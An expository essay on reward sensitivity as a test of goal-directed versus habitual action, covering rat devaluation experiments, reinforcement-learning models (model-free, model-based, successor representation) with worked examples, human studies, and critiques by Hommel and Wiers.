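# Reward sensitivity as a test of goal-directed action

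## Two kinds of action and the tests used to tell them apart

Psychologists call an action goal-directed when the agent performs it because it expects the action to produce an outcome it currently wants. They call an action stimulus-driven, or a habit, when a situation triggers it through a learned link, regardless of the outcome's current value. In the laboratory, researchers usually tell the two apart with a test of reward sensitivity. They make a reward less attractive and measure whether the agent performs the action that earned it less often. They classify the action as goal-directed if it declines and as a habit if it continues as before. The test comes from work with rats, and researchers have since applied it to people.

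A woman who stops at a bakery on her way to work and buys a croissant may do so because she wants one and knows the bakery sells them. Or she may stop because she has reached the corner where she has stopped several hundred times before. The two look the same to an observer. To tell them apart, one would have to change something, for example by giving her a breakfast so large that a croissant no longer appeals, or by having her employer put out free croissants every morning so that the stop gets her nothing she would otherwise lack. If she keeps stopping, habit looks like the better explanation.

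### From will and habit to dual-route models

The contrast dates back to the earliest experiments on action. Narziss Ach, a German psychologist of the early twentieth century, held that the best way to study the will is to make it overcome a habit, and he called his procedure for doing this the combined method. Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, illustrates it with nonsense syllables. Participants first read long lists in which each syllable was followed by a rhyme, such as zup by tup and tel by mel. Then the rule changed, and they had to respond to the same syllables by reordering the letters, so that zup called for puz and tel for let. They were slower and made more mistakes than with syllables they had never rhymed. Ach took the size of this difference as a measure of willpower. It varied between individuals and with the amount of practice on the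 old rule.

Kurt Lewin soon reported results that did not fit this account well. A single repetition sometimes disturbed a strong intention, while 300 repetitions sometimes had no effect. Lewin concluded that a habit's influence depends on its place in what the person is currently trying to do. Someone who sets out to open a door by pushing the handle up will succeed despite thousands of past downward pushes. The old movement is more likely to intrude when opening the door is only a step toward fetching a glass of water from the next room.

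Ach's design survives in the Stroop task, in which participants name the print colour of a word that spells a different colour. The vocabulary has changed more than the method. Psychologists influenced by the computer metaphor of the 1950s and 1960s replaced will and habit with "controlled" and "automatic" processing. More recent terms, taken from reinforcement learning, are model-based control, which means choosing by predicted outcomes, and model-free control, which means choosing by stored values. These theories are called dual-route models because they posit two separate paths to action. In *Towards a Unitary Approach to Human Action Control* (2017), the psychologists Bernhard Hommel and Reinout Wiers, who are critics of all such models, find them in research on addiction, moral reasoning, decision-making and social behaviour. Most of the models pair a slow route that depends heavily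 on task and context with a fast one that depends little on either, and many credit the slow route with rational or socially acceptable conduct.

Hommel points out that some of this work is circular. If "controlled" means complying with the experimenter's instructions, and "automatic" means not controlled, then calling a Stroop error automatic only restates that the participant didn't follow the instructions. A useful criterion would have to be independent of instructions. Researchers who worked with animals needed such a criterion anyway, because they couldn't give their subjects instructions.

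### The belief and desire criteria

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed such a criterion in a 1990 paper on the intentionality of animal action, using "intentional" to mean goal-directed. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates the position, requiring experimental evidence that the action rests on "the rational interaction of an instrumental belief and a desire". An action must therefore meet two criteria. Under the belief criterion, it must depend on knowledge of the link between the action and its outcome. Under the desire criterion, it must depend on the agent's currently wanting that outcome. The model is a piece of practical reasoning whose conclusion depends on both premises: I want a pellet, pressing the lever brings pellets, so I press the lever.

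A pigeon described by Heyes and Dickinson shows how an animal can satisfy one condition without the other. The bird had come to peck at a small visual stimulus that consistently signalled food. The experimenters then switched to an omission schedule, in which pecking the stimulus cancels the food. Pecking died out because the stimulus no longer preceded food. Once the bird had stopped, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles often continue indefinitely. The pigeon no doubt wanted the food, but knowledge of what its pecks did was not governing them, since a bird guided by that knowledge would have kept away from the stimulus for good.

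Contingency degradation is the procedure that bears most directly on belief. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then starts to deliver the same food whether or not the animal presses. In the experiments that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reviews, the animals respond by pressing less. The standard measure of contingency is the difference between two probabilities,

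ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|∼A),

where P(O|A) is the probability of the outcome given the action and P(O|∼A) is its probability without the action. Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in ten and pellets never come otherwise. ΔP is then 0.1. If the experimenter adds free pellets until a moment without a press is also followed by a pellet one time in ten, ΔP drops to zero, although the pellets are as good as ever and the lever pays as often as it did. An agent that pressed because pressing made a difference should stop.

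Experimenters can also ask human participants what they believe. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* compared the actual contingency with people's responding and with their judgements of it, and found that in people with the disorder, behaviour did not match knowledge. This is a good reason for the belief criterion to require that the action depend on the belief, since an agent may know what its action does and still act without using that knowledge.

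Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. Experimenters make an outcome less wanted, then see whether the action that earned it declines. In *Actions and Habits* (2018), Dickinson and Omar Perez link the two criteria by adding that a decline is evidence of goal-directed action only if it comes about through the relation between action and outcome. An animal might slow down for some other reason, such as feeling unwell. The experiment that made the procedure famous was designed to address this problem.

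### Adams and Dickinson's experiment

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), used hungry rats, a lever and two kinds of food pellet, sugar and grain. Perez and Dickinson describe the experiment's steps in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (2019).

1. In training, each rat pressed the lever to earn one kind of pellet. The other kind arrived for free, whatever the rat did.
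2. The experimenters removed the lever. They then let the rat eat one of the two kinds and made it ill afterwards, until it refused that pellet when they offered it. Some rats acquired an aversion to the pellet they had worked for, and others to the free one.
3. The lever came back, but pressing it now produced nothing. Psychologists call this an extinction test.

Rats with an aversion to the pellet they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free pellet.

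The comparison between the groups supports the conclusion. All the rats had learned to press the lever, been ill, and lost their taste for a familiar food. If illness made rats listless or put them off eating in general, it should have done so in both groups. The groups differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one the lever had delivered, so the difference in pressing must come from something the rats had learned about the lever and its food. This single comparison therefore gave Adams and Dickinson evidence about both belief and desire.

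Because the lever was removed in step 2, no rat pressed it and then felt sick, so the illness could not have directly weakened the habit of pressing.

The experimenters withheld the pellets at test because of the same concern. If the lever had still delivered them, a rat would have pressed it, received a pellet that now disgusted it, and pressed less from then on. A rat acting purely from habit would do the same, since a bad result can weaken the link between a situation and a response without any foresight. In an extinction test, the rat doesn't get the pellet, so it can't learn this way. If it has only a habit, that habit formed when the pellets were still good, and nothing has happened since to change it. To press less, the rat must combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever delivers this pellet and that this pellet is now repulsive. The drawback of withholding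 the food is that pressing declines anyway once a lever stops delivering food, so only a difference between the groups counts as evidence.

Some lever pressing also persisted that devaluation did not seem to affect. Dickinson recalled in 2016 that he and Adams had suspected that this remaining pressing was habitual, and they concluded that two processes can contribute to the same action. *Actions and Habits* describes the two systems as adding together to control behaviour, so even for defenders of the division, a single lever press can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

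### What a failed test can mean

In 1982 Adams reported that after extended training, the rats' pressing depended less on the current value of the food. This finding gave the field its standard account of how habits form, in which an action starts out goal-directed and, with repetition, the situation comes to trigger it. The account is appealing because it matches what people say about learning to drive or type.

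The reward schedule matters as well as practice. Every attempt to show a devaluation effect in rats' free lever-pressing before 1981 had failed, and Perez and Dickinson attribute the failures to the use of interval schedules, in which food becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson instead used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules directly. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule, whether the experimenters matched the schedules for the probability that a press produced food or for the rate of food per unit of time.

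Perez and Dickinson explain this by what the animal can learn about its own influence. On a ratio schedule the rate of food Y rises in a straight line with the rate of pressing B,

Y = nB,

where n is the chance that a press pays. On an interval schedule a common approximation is

Y = B / (tB + a),

where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. As B grows, Y levels off at 1/t, and pressing faster then earns nothing more. A rat that presses steadily on such a schedule experiences little correlation between how much it presses and how much it eats. On this account it never forms a strong belief that the lever causes the food. Its pressing survives devaluation because knowledge of the outcome was not supporting the pressing in the first place. The test, run to check for desire, has then picked up a lack of belief.

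Interval training does not always make rats insensitive to devaluation. Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats trained on two levers, each delivering a different food on an interval schedule, responded to devaluation even when only one lever was present at test, whereas rats trained with a single lever on the same schedule did not. The test result therefore depends on how long the animal has trained, the reward schedule, and whether it ever had a choice of levers, even though the movement is the same.

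Tests that change what an animal desires can also be hard to interpret. Experiments by Dickinson and Dawson in the late 1980s showed that a rat trained to work for sugar solution while hungry changes its behaviour when made thirsty only if it has previously consumed sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience it goes on as before, and a hasty experimenter would mistake its behaviour for a habit. Heyes and Dickinson concede that when behaviour fails to change, either the action is not goal-directed or the experimenter has manipulated the wrong variable, so they advise caution about negative results. A positive result is more informative, provided that the controls are as good as those used in 1981.

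### From rats to people

Experimenters can let an animal eat as much of a food as it wants, which devalues the food without making the animal ill. In a common version, a rat learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then eats its fill of one of them. If both actions are goal-directed, the action that earns the other food should decline less. The two foods serve as controls for each other, since tiredness or a general loss of appetite should affect both actions.

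This version suits human volunteers. An experimenter might recruit people who like popcorn, measure how strongly it draws their attention and makes them approach, let them eat until they want no more, and measure again. If the attraction is as strong as before, researchers usually conclude that habit produces it. As Hommel reconstructs the reasoning, satiation has removed the wish for popcorn, so the behaviour cannot come from an active goal of getting popcorn and must be a learned response to the sight of it. Perez and Dickinson count a 2007 study by Valentin and colleagues as evidence that devaluation affects human actions much as it affects those of rats.

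This reasoning works by elimination, so it assumes that a full stomach has removed every reason the person had for acting. That is a small assumption for a hungry rat whose training the experimenter has controlled from the start, but people come to the laboratory with tastes and purposes that no experimenter gave them. Hommel and Wiers do not think that passing or failing such a test sorts human actions into two kinds. They reject three marks that theorists have used to draw the line: independence from intention, insensitivity to reward, and irrationality. Devaluation tests for the second of these, and the dispute over it depends on what it means for an action to be sensitive to reward.

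## What it means for an action to be sensitive to reward

A rat's lever press can depend on reward in four ways. Past pellets may have strengthened the rat's tendency to press. The rat may press faster when pressing earns more. Hunger may make the rat do everything more vigorously, including pressing. And the rat may press less once the pellet has become repulsive, even before it can learn what pressing now brings. The phrase "sensitive to reward" can cover all four, but the desire criterion concerns only the last, in which the action depends on what its outcome is worth to the agent now. A habit can depend on reward in the other three ways.

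### Past reward, reward size and general drive

On most accounts, a habit exists because the action was rewarded in the past, so showing that past reward strengthened an action does not show that the action is goal-directed. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, give the example of Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, who told people at a COVID-19 press conference not to shake hands and right afterwards shook a medical expert's hand. Handshakes had presumably served him well for decades, and he still offered one just after explaining that their value had changed.

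Zhang and colleagues give reward an even smaller part in habits. They hold what they call the value-free view, on which repetition alone builds a habit and reward matters only because it leads people to repeat an action. They compute the strength of a habit, H, from one occasion to the next:

H(next) = H − dH + g(1 − H),

where d is the rate at which the habit decays and g the rate at which it grows. The last term applies only if the person performs the action in the presence of its usual cue. Reward appears nowhere in the formula. In two studies of toothbrushing, with 40 and 79 participants and motion sensors on the brushes, habit strength computed in this way predicted brushing better than the participants' own ratings of their habits. The studies did not vary how rewarding brushing was, so they leave open whether reward also strengthens habits directly.

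If reward strengthens habits, larger rewards should produce stronger habits. A rat that has earned three pellets a press may press faster than a rat that has earned one, without foreseeing any pellets. Habit can also explain the response to a reward offered in advance, provided the offer is familiar. If a high tone always precedes a large reward and a low tone a small one, then after enough trials the high tone can trigger a faster press by itself. Faster work after a new offer, such as an announcement that pay will double today, is harder to explain this way because the person has had no chance to learn a response to that offer.

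General drive strengthens all of an animal's responses, whatever food each one earns. Suppose a rat has two habits, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, with strengths of 4 and 2, and hunger multiplies the strength of every response by 1.5. The hungry rat's tendencies are then 6 and 3, so it performs both actions more vigorously. A large meal would weaken both, which is why satiation experiments compare two actions that earn different foods.

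An action can be sensitive to past reward, reward size or general drive even if the agent does not connect it with a particular outcome and that outcome's current value. An explicit model of how a habit could store past experience helps show why a test for that connection must examine the first choice after a change.

### Stored values and planned values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, took such a model from reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent can learn to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. They identified habits with model-free control and goal-directed actions with model-based control. Both methods estimate Q(s, a), the long-run reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state (situation) s and chooses well from then on.

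A model-free agent keeps a number for each action in each state and corrects it after every experience. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the best-known version of the update rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ,

δ = R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here s′ is the state that followed the action, and R(s′) is the reward the agent found there. The next term is the highest value the agent has stored for any action a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, scales each correction. The prediction error δ is positive if the outcome was better than the stored value implied and negative if it was worse.

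If a lever press leads straight to a pellet worth 10 and η is 0.5, the stored value of pressing starts at 0, rises to 5 after the first pellet, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third, and continues to approach 10. This value is a single number that doesn't record whether the reward was sugar, grain or money. If the pellet becomes repulsive while the rat is away from the lever, the stored value stays the same, because the rule updates it only after a press. Daw and colleagues call this method caching and point out that it directly implies insensitivity to devaluation.

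The same agent is still sensitive to how much reward it has earned. If the pellets had been worth 20, the stored value would have approached 20. In Daw and colleagues' model, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's stored value and β sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. With β at 0.5, an agent choosing between stored values of 10 and 6 takes the better action about 88 per cent of the time. If that action had earned only 8, the agent would take it about 73 per cent of the time. Larger rewards make the action more frequent, even though the agent never predicts an outcome.

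A model-based agent stores something else: which states follow which actions, and what each outcome is worth. It works out the value of an action only when it has to choose. In the same notation, the planning equation is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where T(s′|s, a) is the agent's estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all the states that might follow. To fill in Q(s′, a′), the agent applies the equation again one step further on, and it continues until it reaches the final outcomes. The expression in brackets also appears in the model-free rule. The model-free agent fills it in with what happened after the action on past occasions, and the model-based agent with what it expects to happen next.

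In terms of practical reasoning, T corresponds to the belief and R to the desire. If a rat learns, away from the lever, that the pellet is repulsive, its R for the pellet falls. When the rat next evaluates pressing the lever, it uses the pellet's new value and so assigns the press a lower value.

### Why an agent might use both

Daw and colleagues wanted to explain why an animal should have two methods for estimating the same quantity. Planning uses experience efficiently, since one new fact about a late step immediately affects the estimates for all the earlier steps. But planning takes effort, and in their model each step of the calculation adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds almost no error, though stored values take longer to become accurate and go out of date more easily. The researchers proposed that the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and acts on the more certain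 one.

In a simulated task, a rat presses a lever and then enters a food magazine, the recess where the pellet arrives. Early in training, the planner's estimates were more certain than the stored values for both actions. After long training, the stored value became more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but the planner's estimate remained more certain for entering the magazine. When the simulated rat had two actions earning two foods, it had less experience with each, and the planner's estimates remained more certain for both steps. Simulated devaluation therefore left lever pressing unchanged only after long training with a single action and a single food.

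Experiments with rats show broadly this pattern, although the evidence on magazine entry is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, devaluation had a significant effect on overtrained magazine entries only when the researchers pooled the control group with two groups with brain lesions. The simulations aimed to reproduce the direction of the effects, not their size. Daw and colleagues used both lesion studies and behaviour to link the planner to prefrontal cortex and the stored values to the dorsolateral striatum.

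Not everyone accepts that a habit is a stored value. If repetition alone builds habits, as Zhang and colleagues hold, then habit strength should not be identified with Q. Hommel cites a review that gives other reasons for doubt, including that studies of individual differences have failed to find a link between how strongly people rely on model-free learning and how readily they form habits. On rationality, however, Daw and colleagues partly agree with the critics of dual-route models. They hold that both controllers serve the same rational ends, and that in some circumstances stored values serve those ends better than planning does.

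### Where the senses run together

In arguing against dual-route models, Hommel sometimes moves from one kind of dependence on reward to another. In a standard Stroop task, reading the word gives the right answer on up to half the trials. Hommel notes that the words interfere more when reading gives the right answer more often, and less when it does so less often. He takes this as evidence that habitual tendencies are "clearly very sensitive to the expected outcome".

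An agent could show this effect without expecting any outcome. Suppose a model-free agent receives 1 when reading gives the right answer and 0 when it does not. Its stored value for reading will settle around 0.5 if reading gives the right answer on half the trials and around 0.8 if it does so on 80 per cent. The tendency to read is stronger when reading is rewarded more often because past rewards have strengthened it. People in Stroop experiments may well expect outcomes too, but we cannot determine whether they do from the size of the effect.

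Similarly, Hommel discusses recent theories that explain habits as the result of maximising reward, and describes such a process as one that "depends directly on potential outcomes". But a stored value depends directly on the rewards that past actions earned. It reflects potential outcomes only as far as the future resembles the past, and devaluation experiments are designed to break that resemblance. Hommel is aware of the distinction, since he says in the same discussion that theorists regard model-free action as insensitive to the agent's current goals, but his wording does not always keep to it.

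Defenders of the distinction between habits and goal-directed actions need only claim that a habit is insensitive to the current value of its outcome. If "insensitive to reward" meant unaffected by reward in any way, almost no habit would qualify, and critics could easily reject the distinction. Hommel also objects to satiation tests, arguing that people who are full still have other reasons to act. That objection doesn't depend on which meaning of "insensitive to reward" is used.

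### Stored predictions

A further complication comes from an agent that stores predictions and neither plans nor relies on stored values. For each state it keeps a record of which other states it can expect to visit later, with less weight on visits further off. This record is the successor representation. Carvalho and colleagues define it as

M(s, x) = E[Σ γᵗ I(sₜ₊₁ = x) | s₀ = s],

where E stands for the expected value, the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and I equals 1 if the agent is in state x at that step and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps the worth of each state separately and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

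V(s) = Σ M(s, x) R(x).

It can learn M with an update rule of the same form as the model-free one:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + η[I(s′ = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)].

The only difference is that the agent records whether it arrived at x, while the model-free agent records how much reward it received. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this similarity to argue that choices that look planned may come from computations much like model-free learning. *Reward Bases* explains the advantage of storing M, which lets an agent recompute all its values at once when rewards change.

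### Two tests on three agents

An example with made-up numbers shows how the three agents differ. An agent chooses between actions A and B. A leads to state s1 and then to outcome X, worth 10. B leads to state s2 and then to outcome Y, worth 6. The agent makes no further decisions after s1 or s2. The discount factor γ is 1, so delay does not matter. Once their estimates have settled in training, all three agents value A at 10 and B at 6, and they choose A.

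Test 1 is ordinary outcome devaluation. The agent learns, away from A, B, s1 and s2, that X is now worth 0.

- The model-free agent has stored 10 for A and 6 for B. Nothing has happened to correct either number, so it chooses A and gets something worthless.
- The agent with a successor representation has stored that A leads to X and B to Y. It multiplies those predictions by the new values, gets 0 for A and 6 for B, and chooses B.
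- The model-based agent reasons from A to s1 to X, finds 0 at the end, and chooses B.

In Test 2, X and Y keep their values, but the paths to them change. The experimenter places the agent directly in s1, where it learns that s1 now leads to Y, and then in s2, where it learns that s2 now leads to X. Then the agent chooses between A and B for the first time since the change. B is now the better action because it leads to the outcome worth 10.

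- The model-free agent has learned that s1 is now worth 6 and s2 is worth 10. But it has not taken A or B since then, so their stored values are still 10 and 6, and it chooses A.
- The agent with a successor representation has corrected its predictions for s1 and s2. Its predictions for A and B are still the old ones, so it calculates 10 for A and 6 for B and chooses A.
- The model-based agent combines the old knowledge that A leads to s1 with the new knowledge that s1 leads to Y. It gets 6 for A and 10 for B, and switches to B.

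| Agent | What it stores | Test 1: X falls to 0 | Test 2: s1 and s2 swap outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A value for each action | Chooses A (10 against 6) | Chooses A (10 against 6) |
| Successor representation | Long-run predictions, and the worth of each outcome | Chooses B (0 against 6) | Chooses A (10 against 6) |
| Model-based | Single-step links, and the worth of each outcome | Chooses B (0 against 6) | Chooses B (6 against 10) |

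The table holds only for the first choice after each change. If the model-free agent keeps choosing in Test 1 and receiving the worthless X, it will eventually switch too. With η at 0.5, the first trip through A lowers only the value of s1, from 10 to 5. The second trip lowers the value of A to 7.5 and the third lowers it to 5, which is less than the 6 stored for B, so the agent takes B on the fourth choice. Experimenters use extinction tests to avoid mistaking this relearning for foresight.

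The results also assume that the agents do not replay past experiences between the change and the choice. After learning the new value of s1, an agent could replay remembered steps from A to s1 and correct its stored value for A without taking A again. With enough replay, a model-free agent could pass Test 2.

Whether the agent with a successor representation counts as goal-directed depends on how demanding the belief criterion is. In Test 1 its choice depends on a stored link between action and outcome and on the outcome's current value, which seems to satisfy the belief and desire criteria. Failing Test 2 doesn't obviously disqualify it, since people who act on outdated beliefs are still pursuing goals. However, this agent already has the information it needs. It has recorded that A leads to s1 and that s1 now leads to Y, but it doesn't combine the two records. *Rigid reduced successor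 representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes behaviour of this sort as "not fully goal-directed".

Carvalho and colleagues point out that animal devaluation studies changed only the value of outcomes, not the links between states. In those studies, an animal that planned ahead would have behaved the same as one that used stored predictions. Adams and Dickinson's rats cannot have relied on stored action values alone, but the experiment does not establish that they planned.

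### How people do on both tests

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran both kinds of test on people. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. In a typical game, participants watched two sequences of images, one ending in a high reward, such as $10, and the other in a low one, such as $1. They then said which starting image they preferred.

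In the relearning phase that followed, every sequence began at the middle image, so participants never saw the starting images. In eight games the two final rewards were swapped, as in Test 1. In another eight the rewards stayed the same, but each middle image now led to the other's ending, as in Test 2. In the remaining four nothing changed. Participants then rated the two starting images again, and Momennejad and colleagues measured how far their preference had shifted toward the one that now led to more money.

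A model-free learner would show no shift in either condition, and a pure planner would shift equally in both. A learner using only the successor representation would shift after a change of rewards but not after a change of links. Participants shifted in both conditions, but more after a change of rewards (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). Their shift after a change of links was still far larger than in the games where nothing changed (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). They also took longer to answer after a change of links, as one would expect if they had to do more of the computation when choosing.

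None of the three agents can fully explain these results. Momennejad and colleagues could fit the results with a mixture of planning and stored predictions. But people might instead plan throughout and learn new links more slowly than new rewards. They would then do worse on changed links without storing long-run predictions.

A second experiment, run online, addressed this problem. After exclusions, 88 participants moved a figure through the rooms of a castle, choosing a path at each stage. One condition changed the rewards at the end of the paths, and another changed the available paths. In a third, called policy revaluation, a large reward appeared in a room that participants had previously had little reason to visit. Participants had only a new reward to learn about, so someone who planned but learned links slowly should have had no special difficulty. Stored predictions would fail because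 they reflect the paths a person used to take, which had not led to that room.

Participants found policy revaluation about as hard as a change of paths, and the difference was not significant. In the statistical model, participants' odds of switching to the better first move were roughly 2.2 times as high after a plain change of rewards as after a change of paths, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. Slow learning of links cannot explain why participants struggled with policy revaluation.

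That is good evidence that people store long-run predictions and use them. It is weaker evidence that they also plan at the moment of choice, since replay between the phases could account for some of people's success when paths changed, as Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also did not examine habits after long practice. For the desire criterion, the main result is that changing a reward and changing a path affected people differently. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* observes, however, that researchers had traditionally treated success with either change as a sign of model-based learning. Momennejad and colleagues describe choice from stored predictions as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

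### Passing without predicting an outcome

The successor representation includes a prediction of X, but a fourth agent can pass Test 1 without one. This agent is model-free and uses the same update rule as before. However, it treats its own bodily condition as part of the state, so it stores one set of values for when it is hungry and another for when it is sated with X.

Suppose that the agent begins some training days hungry and others sated, having already eaten all the X it wants. When it is hungry, A earns it 10 and B earns it 6. When it is sated, A still brings X, but X is now worth 0, while B still earns 6. After enough days of both kinds, the agent has stored these four values. The experimenter then feeds it X until it is sated and offers it the choice between A and B. The agent detects that it is sated, looks up the values it learned in that state, and chooses B.

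The agent has passed the devaluation test, because it became less likely to choose A when the outcome lost value, and did so on the first choice, with no new experience of what A brings. But the agent does not represent X. It has learned that A is worth nothing when it feels a certain way, which is a stimulus-driven response to a stimulus inside its body. In Test 2, a hungry agent of this kind chooses A, like any other model-free agent. An agent can therefore pass a devaluation test without having goal-directed control.

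Such an agent is an ordinary model-free learner, because the model-free rule allows anything the agent can detect to count as part of the state. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) defines model-free values as summaries of past reward in a given context. Carvalho and colleagues review evidence that animals learn separate estimates for separate contexts. For example, a response that has died out in one place can return when the animal goes back to where it first learned the response. Hunger and fullness could serve as contexts in the same way.

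But the fourth agent must have taken A while sated and found the result worthless. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never pressed for a pellet that disgusted them, so such a history can't explain their behaviour. It also can't explain the choice of a rat that has worked only while hungry and is then tested for the first time after a meal of one of its two foods. If that rat favours the action that earns the other food, it must have combined what it knows about the actions with what it knows about the foods.

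The rats that had to try sugar solution while thirsty before thirst could guide their lever pressing are a harder case. Like the fourth agent, they needed experience in the relevant bodily condition, but they needed experience of consuming the solution, whereas the fourth agent would need experience of pressing for it. On the standard explanation, a rat has to learn what an outcome is worth in its new condition before it can use that value to guide its actions.

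Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the outcome makes the planner's estimate more certain, so the rats act on that estimate rather than on the stored value. Unlike the standard explanation, theirs predicts that rats would no longer need to taste the outcome if a lesion disabled the system of stored values, because only the planner would be left to guide their actions.

More elaborate tests face the same problem as Test 1. If an agent had often encountered swapped paths, and a coloured light had always signalled the swap, it could store separate values for when the light was on and pass a version of Test 2. An experimenter can exclude such explanations only by combining an action and a change in value that the agent has never encountered together. This is feasible with laboratory rats because the experimenter controls their history.

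This is much harder with people, because most people who like popcorn have been near a bowl of it many times after eating too much, and have learned what another handful is like when they are that full. If they reach for it less after an experimenter has fed them popcorn, they may be weighing an outcome they no longer want, or they may be responding to the feeling of fullness as they have learned to. The experimenter cannot tell which without knowing their history.

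## One action can serve several motives

If a woman keeps reaching for popcorn after eating all she wanted, the usual conclusion is that she is acting from habit, because she no longer has a reason to want it. Hommel and Wiers argue in four steps that this conclusion rests on a mistaken view of why people act.

1. An outcome devaluation procedure removes one reward.
2. Human actions usually serve several motives, at several levels.
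3. An action that survives devaluation may therefore serve the motives that remain.
4. So the fact that it survives does not show that it lacks a goal.

They make this argument about experiments with people and accept that the test may make sense in animal research. The overlapping motives they list include social affiliation, obedience, achievement and the wish for novelty or information.

### Cigarettes and popcorn

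Hommel and Wiers use smoking as their example. A smoker has to reach for the cigarette at the right speed and angle, control the gap between thumb and finger, and pull hard enough to get it out of the packet. Each of these steps has its own goal. The whole act may also confirm the smoker's image of herself and her place in a group. If she has just smoked as much as she wanted, one source of satisfaction is gone, but most of the others remain.

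The argument depends on motives such as self-image and group membership, which are outcomes of smoking that the smoker may still want when she has had enough nicotine. The steps involved in smoking support the argument less well. Getting the finger grip right is a goal, but it is not a reason to smoke. A habit set off by the sight of the packet would need the same control of the fingers, so skilled movement doesn't show that she wants anything from the cigarette.

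Hommel makes the same case with popcorn. A person may like digesting it, feeling it in her mouth, smelling it and hearing it crunch. She may also enjoy the attention of other popcorn-lovers, or having something to do. He calls these "subdesires" and doubts that a full stomach removes all of them. He suggests it would be odd to expect a sated popcorn-lover to behave like someone who never cared for popcorn.

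Suppose popcorn is worth 10 to someone at the cinema: 3 for relieving hunger, 5 for the taste and 2 for the company she shares it with. Sweets are worth 4. If she eats until she is no longer hungry, popcorn is still worth 7. An agent that works out values from current outcomes would therefore choose popcorn before and after the meal, but so would an agent that looks up stored values of 10 and 4. Her choice could distinguish the two only if satiation removed more than 6 from popcorn's value, for example by spoiling the taste as well.

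A finer measure might still separate them. If she chooses many times, following the exponential rule from Daw and colleagues' model with β at 0.5, she would take popcorn about 95 per cent of the time when it is worth 10 and about 82 per cent of the time when it is worth 7. The agent with stored values would stay at 95 per cent. Leftover motives are therefore a good explanation when an action declines only partly after devaluation, but a weaker one when a sensitive measure finds no decline at all.

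Partial declines are common. In *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer effects in individuals with binge eating*, participants who had eaten their fill of one food still pressed the key for it 5.85 times per trial on average, compared with 8.29 times for the other food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes smokers who had just smoked but still made more than 40 per cent of their responses for tobacco. Regular smokers know that they will soon want another cigarette, so continuing to earn them may have made sense.

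### Behaviour that suits the setting

Hommel also asks why the sated popcorn-lover eats the popcorn instead of doing something else with it. She has also learned to buy it, put it in the cupboard, offer it to guests, wipe it off the table and throw away what is left. If satiation left only links between the sight of popcorn and these responses, it would be unclear which response the popcorn should trigger. Yet Hommel reports that sated participants do what suits the setting, which such links alone do not explain. They may eat some popcorn if they are standing in front of it, but they don't clear it away.

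A person might eat popcorn from a bowl beside a screen but clear it off the carpet after a party because long practice has linked each situation to a different response. *Stimulus control of habits* reports experiments with rats that had two responses available and a stimulus that determined which one earned food. The rats' responding could follow the stimulus and still be insensitive to devaluation. In another experiment in the series, the response that matched the stimulus declined after devaluation. Behaviour that fits its setting can therefore be habitual or goal-directed.

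Hommel discusses a study in which people who regularly ate popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. They did not do so in a laboratory room while watching music videos. To explain this, he proposes that people store an action together with the context in which they learned it. The study counts against theories in which popcorn alone triggers eating, but it gives no reason to prefer Hommel's theory to a habit theory that counts the context as part of the stimulus, because both predict the same result.

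Context can also affect whether an animal uses what it knows about an outcome's value. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, rats ate junk food in one place and ordinary chow in another, then learned to press levers in a third. After one lever's food was devalued, the rats favoured the other lever in the chow place and the training place, but not in the junk-food place. They had not learned to press levers in the junk-food place, so an old link between that place and a lever cannot explain the failure. The same rat can pass a devaluation test in one room and fail it in another, so it is risky to label an action a habit after testing it in only one setting.

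### Two responses for two outcomes

The design with two actions and two foods deals with many leftover motives without removing them. Pleasing the experimenter, passing the time and having something to chew are reasons to make either response, so they give no reason to prefer one over the other. If c is the worth of everything the two responses have in common, and x₁ and x₂ are the worth of what only one of them provides, then

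V₁ = c + x₁, V₂ = c + x₂, and so V₁ − V₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The shared part, c, cancels out. Suppose c is 20 and x₁ and x₂ are both 5, so a person chooses each response half the time. If satiation then lowers x₁ to 1, under the same exponential rule she should choose the second response about 88 per cent of the time, whether c is 20 or 200.

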